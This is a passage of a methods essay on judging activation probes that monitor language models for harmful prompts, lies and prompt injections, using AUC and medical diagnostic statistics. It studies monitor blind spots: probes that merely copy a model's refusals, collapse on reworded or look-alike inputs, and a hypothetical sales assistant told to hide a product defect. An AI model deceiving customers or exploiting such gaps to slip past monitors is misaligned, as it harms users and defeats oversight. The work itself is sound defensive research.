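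Saturation can also affect the choice of probe. In *Faithful Latent Harm Monitors Work No Better Than the Model's Own Behaviour*, Mishra, Chatterjee and Maniyar (2026) tested monitors that use a model's activations to judge whether a prompt is harmful. They studied 15 open-weight models and trained some of their linear probes on just 100 harmful and 100 harmless prompts. They chose each probe's layer and regularisation (a penalty on large weights) by cross-validated AUC, which scores each part of the training data with a probe trained on the rest. But every regularisation setting reached an AUC of about 1, so the tie-break rule determined which setting they used.

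Their main rule was to pick the probe with the lowest log-loss, a measure that penalises confident wrong probabilities, and then the weakest regularisation. As a check, they also tried the first setting with the highest AUC, which had the strongest regularisation. The resulting probe's weights pointed almost exactly along the difference between the two classes' average activations.

Mishra and colleagues then tested both probes on 2,248 reworded prompts, such as harmful requests framed as persuasive arguments and harmless ones with violent-sounding words. They set each threshold so that the probe flagged as many harmless prompts as the model refused, a median of 4.5% across models.

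| Where the probe reads | Tie-break | Harmful prompts caught | Link to the model's own refusals |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| End of the user's instruction | Log-loss | 26% | 0.09 |
| End of the user's instruction | First maximum | 25% | 0.10 |
| Just before the reply | Log-loss | 40% | 0.25 |
| Just before the reply | First maximum | 48% | 0.44 |

The last column is 0 for a score that is the same for every model, and 0.49 for the model's own probability of opening its reply with a refusal. Just before the reply, the probe caught 40% of harmful prompts with one tie-break and 48% with the other, a difference that the cross-validated AUCs alone didn't reveal. The 48% was the highest of all 38 monitors in the study, but that probe's score also followed the model's own decision much more closely. A developer who wants an independent check might still prefer the probe that catches 40%, since a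 copy of the model's decision can't flag a harmful request that the model is fully willing to answer.

Log-loss isn't fully reliable for breaking these ties in AUC either. If a probe already separates the held-out cases, scaling up its weights makes its probabilities more confident, which lowers the log-loss without changing the ranking. Choosing by log-loss therefore tends to select weak regularisation, whether or not the resulting direction works better on other data.

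The easy test also ranked some monitors in the wrong order. On new prompts from the same sources as the training data, every activation monitor had an AUC of at least 0.998, while a classifier that used only the words in the prompt had 0.96 to 0.98. On the reworded prompts, the word classifier had an AUC of 0.75. Latent Guard, an earlier monitor that compares a prompt's activations with the average harmful and harmless ones, fell below it, with 0.65 when it used the same training prompts and activations from the end of the instruction.

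Comparing detection rates at a matched false-alarm rate is more useful. With its original training recipe, Latent Guard caught a median of 44% of harmful reworded prompts across the 15 models when it read the last token before the reply, against 32% for the models' own refusals. The median gain within a model was smaller, at 7 points. Part of that gain comes from how Mishra and colleagues counted refusals, by searching replies for stock phrases. Of 135 audited replies that this method counted as answers, only 13 gave harmful help. When Latent Guard read the end of the instruction, where the score was largely independent of the model's decision, it caught 23%.

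### Small gains in medicine

Medical statisticians have complained about AUC's insensitivity for about two decades. Cook (2007), in *Use and Misuse of the Receiver Operating Characteristic Curve in Risk Prediction*, predicted heart attacks and other cardiovascular events in 26,901 initially healthy women followed for about ten years. A model with age, blood pressure and smoking had an AUC of 0.76. Adding any one of three cholesterol measures raised it only to 0.77, although each was highly significant in likelihood-based tests. Someone selecting variables by AUC alone could therefore have left cholesterol out.

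In *Evaluating the added predictive ability of a new marker*, Pencina, D'Agostino and colleagues (2007) cite a similar case, in which adding two risk factors to a model raised the AUC from 0.805 to 0.808 but moved about 30% of people to a different risk category. They warn that this percentage is also misleading, because people can move to the wrong category. Their own measure rises when people who later fall ill move up or people who stay well move down, and falls when the reverse happens. It requires meaningful risk categories, which most probes lack.

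These AUCs are well below 1, so the ceiling isn't the main reason for the small gains. When independent signals with normal noise have separations of $s_1$ and $s_2$, their combined separation is $\sqrt{s_1^2+s_2^2}$. A new signal with a separation of 0.5 has an AUC of 0.64 alone. Adding it to a probe with a separation of 1 raises the AUC from 0.760 to 0.785, but adding it to one with a separation of 3 raises the AUC by only 0.001. The gain in the second case is also small by other measures, as the separation rises only to 3.04 and sensitivity at a 1% false positive rate goes from 75% to 76%.

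McKeigue argues in *Quantifying performance of a diagnostic test as the expected information for discrimination* that an increase in AUC has no direct interpretation, and proposes a measure of information instead. In the binormal model this measure equals $s^2/2$, so it has no upper limit, and the contributions of independent signals add up. The weak signal above adds 0.125 to any probe's value on this measure.

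Cook also objects that an average over all pairs can hide a benefit to a few people. A marker that triples risk might change the recommended treatment for a patient whose risk goes from 8% to 24%, but not for one whose risk goes from 1% to 3%. Similarly, a new feature might greatly improve a probe on one uncommon kind of lie but barely raise its overall AUC.

### Rare positives

Even a probe that separates the two classes very well can produce mostly false alarms if the behaviour is rare. Suppose one conversation in 1,000 contains a lie, and a probe has a sensitivity of 95% and a false positive rate of 1%. In a million conversations, it catches 950 lies but also flags 9,990 of the 999,000 honest conversations. Only 950 of its 10,940 alarms, or about 9%, are correct. On a test set with equal numbers of honest and lying conversations, about 99% of its alarms would be correct.

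This calculation does not depend on the AUC. A probe with that sensitivity and false positive rate at one threshold could have any AUC from 0.94 to 0.9995, depending on the rest of its ROC curve. Whatever the AUC, 9% of the probe's alarms at that threshold would be correct.

Rarity is a property of the population and saturation is a limit of the AUC scale, but the two interact. Rare behaviours call for strict thresholds, where probes with almost the same AUC can perform very differently. For example, if two probes have separations of 4 and 8, and both thresholds are four standard deviations above the average negative, each probe raises about 32 false alarms per million conversations. The first catches half of the 1,000 lies and the second catches practically all of them, although their AUCs are 0.998 and 1.000. Real scores may not follow a normal distribution that far into the tail, so only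 a very large sample of negatives could confirm these figures.

An AUC calculated over single checks also leaves out the false alarms that accumulate when a monitor checks the same task repeatedly. With a 5% false positive rate per check, ten independent checks have a 40% chance of producing at least one false alarm (Gao, 2026, *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies*).

### Alternatives and the mix of cases

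Several other measures avoid some of these problems, but they all still depend on the test cases. Suppose a probe's positives score, on average, four standard deviations above its easy negatives and one above its hard negatives. The table compares a population with only easy negatives to one where 10% of the negatives are hard.

| Measure | Easy negatives only | 10% hard negatives |
| --- | --- | --- |
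| AUC | 0.998 | 0.974 |
| Separation in standard deviations | 4.0 | 3.1 |
| Partial AUC (average sensitivity at false positive rates up to 10%) | 0.98 | 0.75 |
| Sensitivity at a 1% false positive rate | 95% | 39% |
| Precision with one positive per 1,000 cases, threshold unchanged | 8.7% | 1.1% |

Replacing AUC with a measure of performance at a strict threshold makes the choice of test cases more important, because such measures change more than AUC does when the mix changes. Hard negatives are a small share of the positive-negative pairs that AUC is computed from, but they make up most of the highest-scoring negatives, which determine how a strict threshold performs.

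**Sensitivity at a fixed false positive rate** is the measure closest to what a monitor's operator needs to know, and it doesn't always track AUC. In *Activation Probes Are Reliable With a Handful of Positive Examples*, Tyagi and Heimersheim (2025) trained spam probes on one to ten real positives. Adding synthetic positives raised AUC by 0.026 on average and sensitivity at a 1% false positive rate by 0.104. When they trained probes on emails and tested them on text messages, training with many more negatives than positives raised AUC by 0.012 but lowered sensitivity by 0.031, compared with balanced training.

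Certifying a threshold takes many independent negatives. By a formula that Gao uses, 95% confidence requires at least 59 for a 5% false positive rate, 299 for 1% and 2,995 for 0.1%. With fewer than about a hundred negatives, a certified threshold can be far stricter than intended. Gao's monitor for high-stakes prompts had an AUC of 0.957 but caught only 64% of positives at a threshold meant to allow 5% false positives. The actual false positive rate was 0.7%, at which the binormal model would predict a sensitivity of 48%, so the ranking was better than the 64% suggests.

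Gao also reports a monitor for prompt injections with an AUC of 0.922 that caught none of 38 positive cases. These two results are not fully comparable, because the AUC compares single attempts at a task, while each case groups ten attempts. Two related monitors are a clearer warning, because their thresholds were set for a 10% false-alarm rate but produced rates of 19% and 20% on the test data.

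Comparing two detectors at a matched false-alarm rate likewise gives different results depending on which negatives are used to set the rate. Mishra and colleagues compared a linear probe, trained on 2,000 examples per class, with the model's own refusals. When they set the rate on all the harmless reworded prompts, the probe caught 2 percentage points fewer harmful prompts than the refusals did. It caught 8 points fewer when they used harmless prompts written in the style of jailbreaks (attempts to get around a model's safety training), and 47 points more when they used only harmless prompts with alarming words. In that last case, the probe also flagged 59% of the harmless jailbreak-style prompts.

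Partial AUC covers only the part of the ROC curve that an operator might use, and doesn't depend on a single threshold. In one of Gao's experiments on predicting refusals, training for partial AUC lowered the full AUC from 0.934 to 0.918. At the threshold set for a 10% false-alarm rate, detection rose from 78% to 81% and actual false alarms fell from 8.7% to 6.7%. A version designed for a 5% rate failed, with detection falling from 72% to 57%. Gao had already seen the test results and treats the experiment as exploratory.

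Separation in standard deviations can distinguish probes whose AUCs are all 1.000. Unlike AUC, it changes if a researcher converts the scores to probabilities, and a few extreme scores can distort it. A probe with a larger separation on easy cases isn't necessarily better on hard ones. In the earlier model with a surface cue, the probe with the larger separation on ordinary negatives had the smaller separation on matched negatives.

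An operator can use precision at a stated prevalence to estimate how many alarms will be false. Researchers can calculate it from sensitivity and the false positive rate, so they don't need a test set in which positives are rare. But when positives are rare, a small error in the false positive rate can change precision a lot. Ten false alarms among 1,000 negatives are compatible with a true rate from about 0.5% to 1.8%. With a sensitivity of 95% and one positive per 1,000 cases, precision could be anywhere from 5% to 17%.

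### The case for AUC

Van Calster, Collins and colleagues (2024), in *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions*, reviewed 32 measures and still recommend AUC as essential. They reject the claim that it misleads when positives are rare. They argue that AUC measures how well a model ranks cases and should not be expected to reflect that some mistakes are worse than others. AUC also has a plain interpretation, and a wrong model can't be expected to score higher on it than the correct one.

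They are more critical of two alternatives to AUC. Partial AUC requires a minimum acceptable sensitivity or specificity, but what is acceptable depends on prevalence and on the other error rate, so they see no basis in decision theory for fixing it in advance. The area under the precision-recall curve, which plots precision against sensitivity, changes with prevalence and ignores true negatives. The objection to partial AUC seems weaker for a monitor whose staff can review only a fixed number of alarms, since that limit restricts which thresholds are usable.

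AUC is especially useful before anyone has chosen a threshold or knows how common a behaviour is. It also uses every pair of cases, so in a small test set it is usually a steadier estimate than sensitivity at a 1% false positive rate, which depends on a handful of negatives. But Van Calster and colleagues stress that a high AUC alone, however high, does not make a model useful. They recommend reporting it with a check of the predicted probabilities, a measure of practical benefit and a plot of the predicted probabilities in each class. A similar plot of a probe's raw scores would clearly show the difference between separations of 4 and 8.

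## Evaluation designs whose estimates carry over to new settings

Test sets rarely contain the same mix of cases as the setting where a probe will run. Researchers can sometimes still calculate the probe's AUC in the new setting if they know how the two mixes differ and the probe scores each kind of case the same way in both.

Adjusting only for how common a condition is isn't enough. Usher-Smith and colleagues give the hypothetical example of a family doctor considering a test for bacterial infection. In a study of 40 infected patients from one hospital clinic and 60 controls from another, the test had a sensitivity and specificity of 97%. About 10% of the doctor's own patients with such symptoms have a bacterial infection, so the doctor calculates that a positive result would be right 78% of the time. This calculation adjusts for the share of infected patients but still relies on accuracy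 measured in different kinds of patient. A second study, in the general population, found a sensitivity of 72% and a specificity of 92%, so a positive result would be right only 50% of the time.

### What has to stay the same

Liu, Mao and Wang (2025), in *An Estimand-Focused Approach for AUC Estimation, Generalization, and Comparison*, argue that researchers should tie every AUC to a named target population, meaning the cases to which the claim applies. They also list assumptions under which data from one population can give the AUC in another. For a probe and a set of case types, these come down to three conditions:

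1. Every type of positive and negative in the target population also occurs in the test set.
2. Within each type and label, the probe's scores have the same distribution in both.
3. The researcher knows, or can infer, how common each type is among the target's positives and among its negatives.

Statisticians call the first condition positivity. The second condition fails if, for example, stories with lying characters are 200 words long in the test set but 5,000 words long in use, and length affects the score. It can also fail when a developer updates the language model, because the same text then produces different activations.

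Defining types more narrowly makes the second of these conditions easier to meet but the first harder. If every distinct text counted as its own type, the second would hold automatically, since a fixed probe on a fixed model always gives the same input the same score. But the first would fail, because hardly any text from the target population would also be in the test set. With broad types such as "fiction", the first condition is easy to meet but the second is doubtful.

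Knowing which differences between test cases affect a probe's accuracy helps in choosing the types. Steingrimsson, Gatsonis and Dahabreh (2021), in *Transporting a prediction model for use in a new target population*, introduced the term "prediction error modifier" for a variable associated with the size of a model's errors. If a probe works equally well in French and English, the mix of languages can change without affecting its AUC much. Many variables appear to be modifiers only because they are correlated with other modifiers. In Elie and Coste's data on cervical smears, accuracy seemed to vary with smoking, education and European origin, but when all the factors were in one regression, only HPV infection, age and the study setting had independent effects. A similar regression for a probe could keep the list of types short.

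The third condition is hard to meet with contrast pairs. Medical researchers often have records from the target population without diagnoses, so they assume that patients of the same type are equally likely to be ill in the study and target populations. In a set of contrast pairs, however, the experimenter makes half the cases of every type positive. Suppose a company's traffic is half sales chats and half fiction, and that 10% of the sales chats and 0.1% of the fiction contain a lie. Then 99% of the lies are in sales chats, but a researcher who took the rate of lying from the contrast pairs would conclude that half of them are in fiction.

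Steingrimsson, Wen and colleagues (2024), in *Interpretable meta-analysis of model or marker performance*, offer a partial remedy when the overall rate of positives in the target is known. They multiply the odds of being positive by the same factor in every type, choosing the factor that gives that overall rate. This doesn't help with contrast pairs, because every type starts with a 50% rate of positives and the adjusted rates are still equal.

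### Reweighting the test cases

If the three conditions hold, the calculation is simple. Each test case gets a weight $w$, which is its type's share of that class in the target population divided by its share in the test set. The estimate is

$$\widehat{\text{AUC}}_{\text{target}} = \frac{\sum_i \sum_j w_i\, w_j\, I(s_i, s_j)}{\sum_i \sum_j w_i\, w_j}$$

where $i$ runs over the positives and $j$ over the negatives, and $I$ is 1 if the positive scores higher, ½ for a tie and 0 otherwise. The estimator of Liu and colleagues has this form, with each weight equal to one over the case's chance of entering the study. With a few distinct types, the formula gives the weighted average of AUCs over pairs of types, with the target's shares in place of the test set's.

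The earlier probe with AUCs of 0.99 against easy negatives and 0.65 against hard ones scores 0.82 on equal numbers of each. To predict its AUC in a population where 10% of negatives are hard, the weights are:

| Negatives | Share of test set | Share of target | Weight | AUC |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Easy | 50% | 90% | 1.8 | 0.99 |
| Hard | 50% | 10% | 0.2 | 0.65 |

The prediction is (1.8 × 0.99 + 0.2 × 0.65)/2, or 0.956.

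Unequal weights make the estimate noisier. A common rule of thumb for the effective number of cases is $(\sum w)^2/\sum w^2$, which gives about 61 for the 100 negatives here. The effective number falls much further if the test set has very few cases of a type that is common in the target. If 2 of 100 test negatives are hard but half of the target's negatives are, each hard test negative gets a weight of 25 and the effective number is about 8.

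Reweighting can't correct for a type of negative that is missing from the test. Suppose the target's negatives are 80% easy (AUC 0.99), 10% hard (AUC 0.65) and 10% of a missing type (AUC 0.20). Weighting the two known types eight to one gives a forecast of (8 × 0.99 + 0.65)/9, or 0.952. The true AUC is 0.8 × 0.99 + 0.1 × 0.65 + 0.1 × 0.20, or 0.877, and the researcher couldn't detect the error from the test data.

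A researcher who knows what share of the target's negatives fit none of the tested types can bound the overall AUC. Suppose that share is 10% and the AUC against the other 90% is 0.952. The AUC against the untested 10% must be between 0 and 1, so the overall AUC is between 0.9 × 0.952 = 0.857 and 0.957. To estimate this share, someone has to sort a random sample of the target's cases into the known types and count those that don't fit.

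A change within a type is harder to notice. If the probe's AUC against hard negatives is 0.50 in use instead of 0.65, the actual overall AUC with 10% hard negatives is 0.941, close to the forecast of 0.956. With 50% hard negatives, it is 0.745, compared with a forecast of 0.82.

The estimate for a new setting also depends on which quantity the researcher assumes will stay the same. *Transportability of Prognostic Markers* (2025) provides code for three assumptions: that predictive values stay the same, that sensitivity and specificity do, or that a common odds ratio connects the two populations. Suppose a probe has a sensitivity of 80% and a specificity of 90% on a balanced test set. Then 89% of the cases it flags are positive, and so are 18% of the cases it doesn't flag. Those two percentages can't both hold in a population where only 10% of cases are positive, because together they imply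 that at least 18% are. If sensitivity and specificity stay the same instead, 47% of the cases the probe flags in that population are positive.

### Case-mix correction in medicine

Medical statisticians often start with a risk model whose AUC has changed in a new hospital, and ask whether the model is wrong there or the patients are just harder to tell apart. In *External validity of risk models*, Vergouwe, Moons and Steyerberg (2010) proposed benchmark values to separate these explanations.

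Nieboer, van der Ploeg and Steyerberg (2016), in *Assessing Discriminative Performance at External Validation of Clinical Prediction Models*, explain how to calculate one. For each new patient, they take the model's predicted probability of the outcome and use it to draw a simulated outcome at random. They repeat this at least 100 times per patient and calculate the AUC for the simulated outcomes. This is the AUC that the model would have among these patients if its predictions were correct. Their simulations show why it is useful:

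| New population | AUC in original population | AUC in new population | Benchmark |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Same as the original | 0.92 | 0.92 | 0.92 |
| Patients more alike, predictor equally strong | 0.92 | 0.88 | 0.88 |
| Patients more varied, predictor weaker | 0.92 | 0.92 | 0.96 |

In the second row, the AUC fell although the model was still right. In the third row, the model had become less accurate, but the patients were easier to tell apart and the AUC didn't change. So a probe with the same AUC on two test sets may work less well on one of them.

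Nieboer and colleagues also tested a model that predicts death within six months of a brain injury. Its AUC was 0.71 in the original trial and between 0.64 and 0.85 in 14 other studies. In one study the AUC was 0.68 and the benchmark was 0.69, so the slight drop from 0.71 came mostly from a more uniform group of patients. In another, the AUC was 0.69 and the benchmark was 0.77, which suggests a fault in the model.

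This benchmark requires meaningful probabilities, which a probe trained on easily separated contrast pairs usually doesn't produce. Doubling all the probe's scores before converting them to probabilities would leave its AUC unchanged but raise the benchmark. Vergouwe and colleagues' other benchmark avoids this problem because it is the AUC of a model refitted to the new data. Natarajan and colleagues made essentially this comparison when they trained a new probe for each deception dataset.

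In *A new framework to enhance the interpretation of external validation studies*, Debray, Vergouwe and colleagues (2015) add a step before interpreting the AUC. They train a second "membership" model to tell whether a patient comes from the original sample or the new one, using the outcome and the same predictors as the prediction model. If it can tell them apart, the new study tests whether the prediction model transports to different patients; otherwise, the study only shows that the result is reproducible among similar ones.

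A model for diagnosing blood clots in the leg, for example, had an AUC of 0.79 among the 1,295 patients used to develop it.

| New sample | Patients | AUC of the membership model | AUC of the diagnostic model |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Primary care, first sample | 791 | 0.56 | 0.76 |
| Primary care, second sample | 1,028 | 0.71 | 0.82 |
| Secondary care | 1,756 | 0.68 | 0.85 |

The first sample was nearly indistinguishable from the original, so its AUC is weak evidence of how well the model would perform on other kinds of patient. The other two samples were more varied, which partly explains why the model separated ill from healthy patients better in them.

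A probe's developers could train a membership model to distinguish test prompts from real traffic. An AUC near 0.5 for this model would be reassuring. A high AUC would be harder to interpret, since a good text classifier could probably recognise one researcher's prompts by habits of style that don't affect the probe.

A membership model can also supply the weights for reweighting. *Propensity-based standardization to enhance the validation and interpretation of prediction model discrimination* (2023) did this for eight blood-clot models in 12 datasets. The models' AUCs varied less between datasets after reweighting, so differences between patients had caused part of the variation. In simulations, the method gave unbiased estimates only when the membership model allowed for nonlinear relationships and the positivity condition held.

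Liu and colleagues show how to weight test cases when the owner of the target data shares only summary statistics. They choose weights that make the test set's averages match the target's. A company could therefore publish the share of its conversations in each category, and outside researchers could reweight their own test sets to match without seeing any of the company's conversations.

Other methods use unlabelled cases from the target itself. Li, Gatsonis and colleagues (2022), in *Estimating the area under the ROC curve when transporting a prediction model*, developed three estimators of this kind. They applied them to a lung-cancer model built on data from a screening trial, and estimated its AUC in a nationally representative sample of Americans. Steingrimsson, Wen and colleagues extend the approach to several source studies. One version replaces the missing labels with estimated probabilities:

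$$\widehat{\text{AUC}}_{\text{target}} = \frac{\sum_{i \neq j} m_i\,(1-m_j)\, I(s_i, s_j)}{\sum_{i \neq j} m_i\,(1-m_j)}$$

Here $i$ and $j$ run over the target's unlabelled cases, and $m_i$ is the estimated chance that case $i$ is positive. For a probe, $m_i$ must depend on the score as well as the type. Otherwise, the formula treats the probe as unable to separate positives from negatives of the same type. A "doubly robust" version combines this formula with reweighting, and gives the right answer in large samples if either the weights or the probabilities are right. For rare behaviours, the probabilities are the weak point. If the true rate is one in 1,000, a model that gives ordinary conversations a 0.2% chance of being positive adds about twice the true number of positives from those conversations alone.

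### Four ways to build a test set

| Design | What it can estimate | What it leaves out | Main cost |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Constructed contrast pairs | AUC on the kinds of case the experimenter wrote | How common those kinds are in use, and any kinds nobody wrote | Low: writing prompts and running the model |
| Matched pairs graded by difficulty | AUC for each combination of grades, ready for reweighting | The same | Moderate: more cases, and people to grade them |
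| Cases sampled from use | AUC in the target population, and the share of each type | Positives too rare to appear in the sample | High: reading and labelling many conversations |
| Grid of training and test settings | How much the AUC changes from one setting to another | Settings unlike those in the grid | Moderate: one labelled dataset per setting |

A random sample of conversations from actual use is the only one of these designs that estimates the target AUC without assumptions about types of test case, but it requires a lot of labelling when positives are rare. If one conversation in 1,000 contains a lie, staff would have to read about 50,000 conversations to find 50 lies. At three minutes each, that would take 2,500 hours.

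Finding lies takes much less reading if staff start with the flagged conversations. The probe described earlier, with a sensitivity of 95% and a false positive rate of 1%, would produce 50 correct alarms in about 580. But only one in 20,000 unflagged conversations would contain a lie that the probe missed. If staff read 3,000 unflagged conversations at random and found no lies, the rate of lies among unflagged conversations could still, with 95% confidence, be as high as one in 1,000, which would put the probe's sensitivity as low as 49%. Reading more of the conversations that score just below the threshold would help, as long as every conversation has some chance of being selected and staff record that chance for each one they read.

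Negatives from real use are much easier to get than positives. If one conversation in 1,000 contains a lie, a researcher can treat 1,000 random conversations as honest without reading them and expect about one mistake. That sample is large enough to estimate the false positive rate at a moderate threshold, and it also shows how common each type of negative is. If 20 of the 1,000 are hard negatives, the true share is probably between about 1% and 3%. For the probe with AUCs of 0.99 and 0.65, that uncertainty changes the predicted AUC by only about 0.003 either way.

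A practical compromise is to combine real negatives with constructed positives, but the probe may then separate the two groups because the positives are artificial. Adding constructed honest replies makes it possible to check for this. These replies are negatives, like the real conversations, so the AUC between them and the real conversations should be about 0.5 if construction doesn't affect the score and both groups have the same mix of types of test case.

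A grid tests each probe on every setting, including those it wasn't trained on. Ten settings give 100 AUCs, but the researcher has to collect activations for only ten datasets, and scoring the probes takes little compute. Li, Fan and Zhuang made a small grid with three places to hide an attack: a banner on a web page, the text that accompanies the page, and the output of a tool. Each time, they trained a probe on two of these places and tested it on the third.

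| Attack left out of training | AUC on that attack | 95% interval |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Banner | 0.512 | 0.399 to 0.618 |
| Page text | 0.592 | 0.478 to 0.717 |
| Tool output | 0.752 | 0.616 to 0.887 |

The average, 0.62, isn't a forecast for any particular setting. Steingrimsson, Wen and colleagues make the same objection to ordinary meta-analysis, which averages results over studies without specifying which population the average describes. The spread in a grid is more informative because it indicates how wrong a forecast for a fourth kind of attack might be, but with only three settings the spread is very uncertain.

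### A protocol for one behaviour

Suppose a company supplies a sales assistant to retailers. It wants a probe that detects when a retailer has instructed the assistant to hide a product defect and the assistant has done so. An evaluation could follow these steps:

1. Name the target population. This could be all replies to customers in one month, from one version of the language model. Define a positive case, and decide who or what will label it.
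2. List the types of positive and negative, and grade their difficulty without using the probe. Two people who haven't seen any scores could grade how openly each system prompt asks for concealment, and how closely each honest reply resembles a dishonest one.
3. Write matched cases for each grade, and sort a random sample of real conversations into the same types to estimate their shares. Count those that fit no type.
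4. Calculate the AUC for every combination of positive and negative type, and reweight to the target's shares.
5. Do the same for a baseline that doesn't use activations, such as a classifier based on length, position and word counts.
6. Once the probe is running, check a random sample of unflagged replies as well as the flagged ones, and correct for the different chances of being checked.
7. Calculate uncertainty by resampling items, such as products or conversations, instead of single replies.

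The fourth step might produce a table like this one, with invented AUCs:

| Positive cases | Routine question | Honest answer about a defect, no instruction to hide it | Honest answer despite an instruction to hide the defect |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Explicit order to deny the defect | 0.99 | 0.90 | 0.60 |
| Vague order to keep the customer happy | 0.93 | 0.75 | 0.40 |

With equal numbers of every type, the AUC is 0.76. If the negatives in real traffic are 95% routine questions, 4% honest answers without an instruction and 1% honest answers despite one, the AUC is 0.98 for explicit orders and 0.92 for vague ones. The company probably doesn't know how common each kind of order is, but the overall AUC must lie between 0.92 and 0.98. If it ran the probe only on conversations about defects, and 20% of the negatives were honest answers despite an instruction, the AUC would be 0.84 for explicit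 orders and 0.68 for vague ones. The company can therefore use the same table to estimate the AUC for several target populations, which it couldn't do with a single pooled AUC.

How far the result applies depends on how the new setting differs from the cases sampled. *Scoping review of methodology for aiding generalisability and transportability* gives the example of a model developed in Manchester hospitals. Using it in all UK hospitals requires it to generalise to a wider population that includes the original one, while using it in primary care requires it to transport to a separate population. For the sales assistant, a forecast for all retailers based on a few of them requires the result to generalise, and a forecast for a medical chatbot requires it to transport.

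The baseline in step 5 should use only information available in practice, and its result should limit what researchers claim. If a baseline does as well as the probe, or the probe can't distinguish an attack from a harmless look-alike, Li, Fan and Zhuang would allow researchers to say that the probe separates clean cases from this kind of attack on this data, but not that it detects malicious content.

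Li, Fan and Zhuang's probes for attacks in page text and tool output had AUCs above 0.7. When the probes had to distinguish the attacks from harmless text of roughly the same length in the same places, the AUCs fell to 0.355 and 0.362, which means the probes tended to rank the harmless text above the attacks.

Some of these checks need little extra computation. The baseline needed no extra runs of the language model. The three kinds of harmless banner needed about 240 runs, roughly one per banner for each of 80 recorded tasks, on top of 2,904 runs for the original cases. Reading real conversations would take far more time than running any of these tests.

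### How many cases are enough

Dividing a test set into types leaves fewer cases for each AUC. For a score unrelated to the label, Hai and Li give the standard deviation of the measured AUC as

$$\sigma_0 = \sqrt{\frac{n_+ + n_- + 1}{12\, n_+\, n_-}}$$

where $n_+$ and $n_-$ are the numbers of positives and negatives. With 50 of each, this is $\sqrt{101/30{,}000}$, or 0.058.

| Positives | Negatives | Standard deviation under chance | Middle 95% of AUCs |
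| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 20 | 20 | 0.092 | 0.32 to 0.68 |
| 50 | 50 | 0.058 | 0.39 to 0.61 |
| 50 | 5,000 | 0.041 | 0.42 to 0.58 |
| 200 | 200 | 0.029 | 0.44 to 0.56 |
| 1,000 | 1,000 | 0.013 | 0.47 to 0.53 |

When a random score is tested on 50 positives and 50 negatives, its AUC has a standard deviation of 0.058. Using 5,000 negatives reduces this only to 0.041, and adding more would barely lower it further. The number of positives therefore limits the precision, however much ordinary traffic a company can use as negatives. In a large table, some AUCs will also look high or low by chance. Across 20 separate cells with 50 positives and 50 negatives each, a random score would have an AUC outside 0.39 to 0.61 in about one cell.

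AUC estimates vary less from sample to sample when the true AUC is high. In the binormal model, with 50 cases in each class, the estimate has a standard deviation of about 0.03 when the true AUC is 0.90. That is still too large to show that a probe with an AUC of 0.92 is better than one with 0.90, unless both probes score the same cases and tend to make the same mistakes.

Small tests can also miss a real signal. With 50 cases in each class, a probe needs a true AUC of about 0.64 to have an 80% chance of beating random scores at the 5% level (one-sided). Hai and Li convert this kind of requirement into a minimum purity, the share of cases that must carry a signal before a test is likely to detect it. For a separation of 2 and 100 test cases, their approximation gives a minimum of about a quarter. If only lies can carry the signal, and lies without it look like honest replies, the minimum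 is about a third of the lies. An AUC near 0.5 on 50 uninstructed lies is therefore compatible with a strong signal in a fifth of them. Hai and Li argue that an auditor should call such a result underpowered rather than report that the model is unbiased.

Zhou, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *Sample size determination for external validation of risk models with binary outcomes*, treat choosing the sample size as a central part of planning a validation study. For probes, the number of items, such as tasks, can matter more than the number of cases, such as steps within those tasks. Suppose 20 tasks contribute ten steps each, and scores from the same task have a correlation of 0.5. For estimating an average score, those 200 steps provide about as much information as 36 independent steps.

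Resampling by item accounts for this. A researcher draws items at random with replacement until there are as many as in the original test set, keeps all the cases belonging to each drawn item, and recalculates the AUC. Li, Fan and Zhuang resampled whole tasks 1,000 times. For contrast pairs, this method can narrow the interval, because an item that raises the positive's score often raises the negative's too, and the two effects partly cancel.

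These intervals cover only the choice of test items, not the variation from training the probe on different data, as Li, Fan and Zhuang point out. Their warning rule also depends on sample size. It triggers when the interval for an attack against a harmless look-alike contains 0.5, which is more likely in a smaller study. They treat the rule as a prompt for further testing, which seems right.

### Medical standards and the record on probes

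Medicine has separate standards for reporting a study and for judging one. *The STARD-AI reporting guideline for diagnostic accuracy studies using artificial intelligence* (Sounderajah, Guni and colleagues, 2025) sets out the minimum that a study of an AI-based test should report. One item in its checklist covers the test's intended use and how it fits into an existing or new workflow. Probe papers often mention monitoring too vaguely for readers to work out a case mix.

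Reviewers use QUADAS to judge whether a diagnostic study is biased and whether it applies to their question. According to the University of Bristol's outline of the current version, *QUADAS-3* (2026), reviewers first state their questions and describe an ideal accuracy trial for each one, then compare real studies with that ideal. In the new version, they also assess each accuracy estimate separately instead of giving one judgement to a whole study. That would suit probe papers, which can report one AUC from contrast pairs and another from realistic conversations, each with very different weaknesses. With PROBAST+AI, a related tool for prediction models, reviewers assess a model's development separately from its evaluation, which is also useful for probes.

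No medical standard was written for activations, so the protocol matches those standards only loosely. In the table, "proposal" marks a step borrowed from medicine that has no known trial on activation probes.

| Step | Medical counterpart | Record on probes |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Name the target population | Intended use in STARD-AI, ideal trial in QUADAS-3 | Mostly a proposal |
| Grade difficulty without the probe | Reporting the severity of disease | Bulut used human grades for mathematics problems; a proposal for instructed behaviours |
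| Calculate AUC by case type | Reporting accuracy by subgroup | Tried by Kale and Vishwanath and by Li, Fan and Zhuang |
| Reweight to the target's mix | Case-mix correction | Kale and Vishwanath projected workloads for an assumed mix; a proposal for AUC |
| Compare with a baseline without activations | Comparison with an existing test | Tried in several studies |
| Check unflagged cases at random | Correction for verification bias | Proposal |
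| Resample by item | Analysis of clustered data | Tried by Li, Fan and Zhuang |

Most of the steps researchers have tried concern how to interpret a probe's score on a given test set. They have largely not tested the steps that connect the test set to a population, probably because these require access to real traffic and a decision about where the probe will run.

Li, Fan and Zhuang fixed their main probe and five success criteria before training the probe on real data. They added the baseline and the harmless banners only after seeing the AUC of 0.998, so they describe those checks as exploratory. A later study could plan both checks in advance, with enough cases of each type for either result to be informative.
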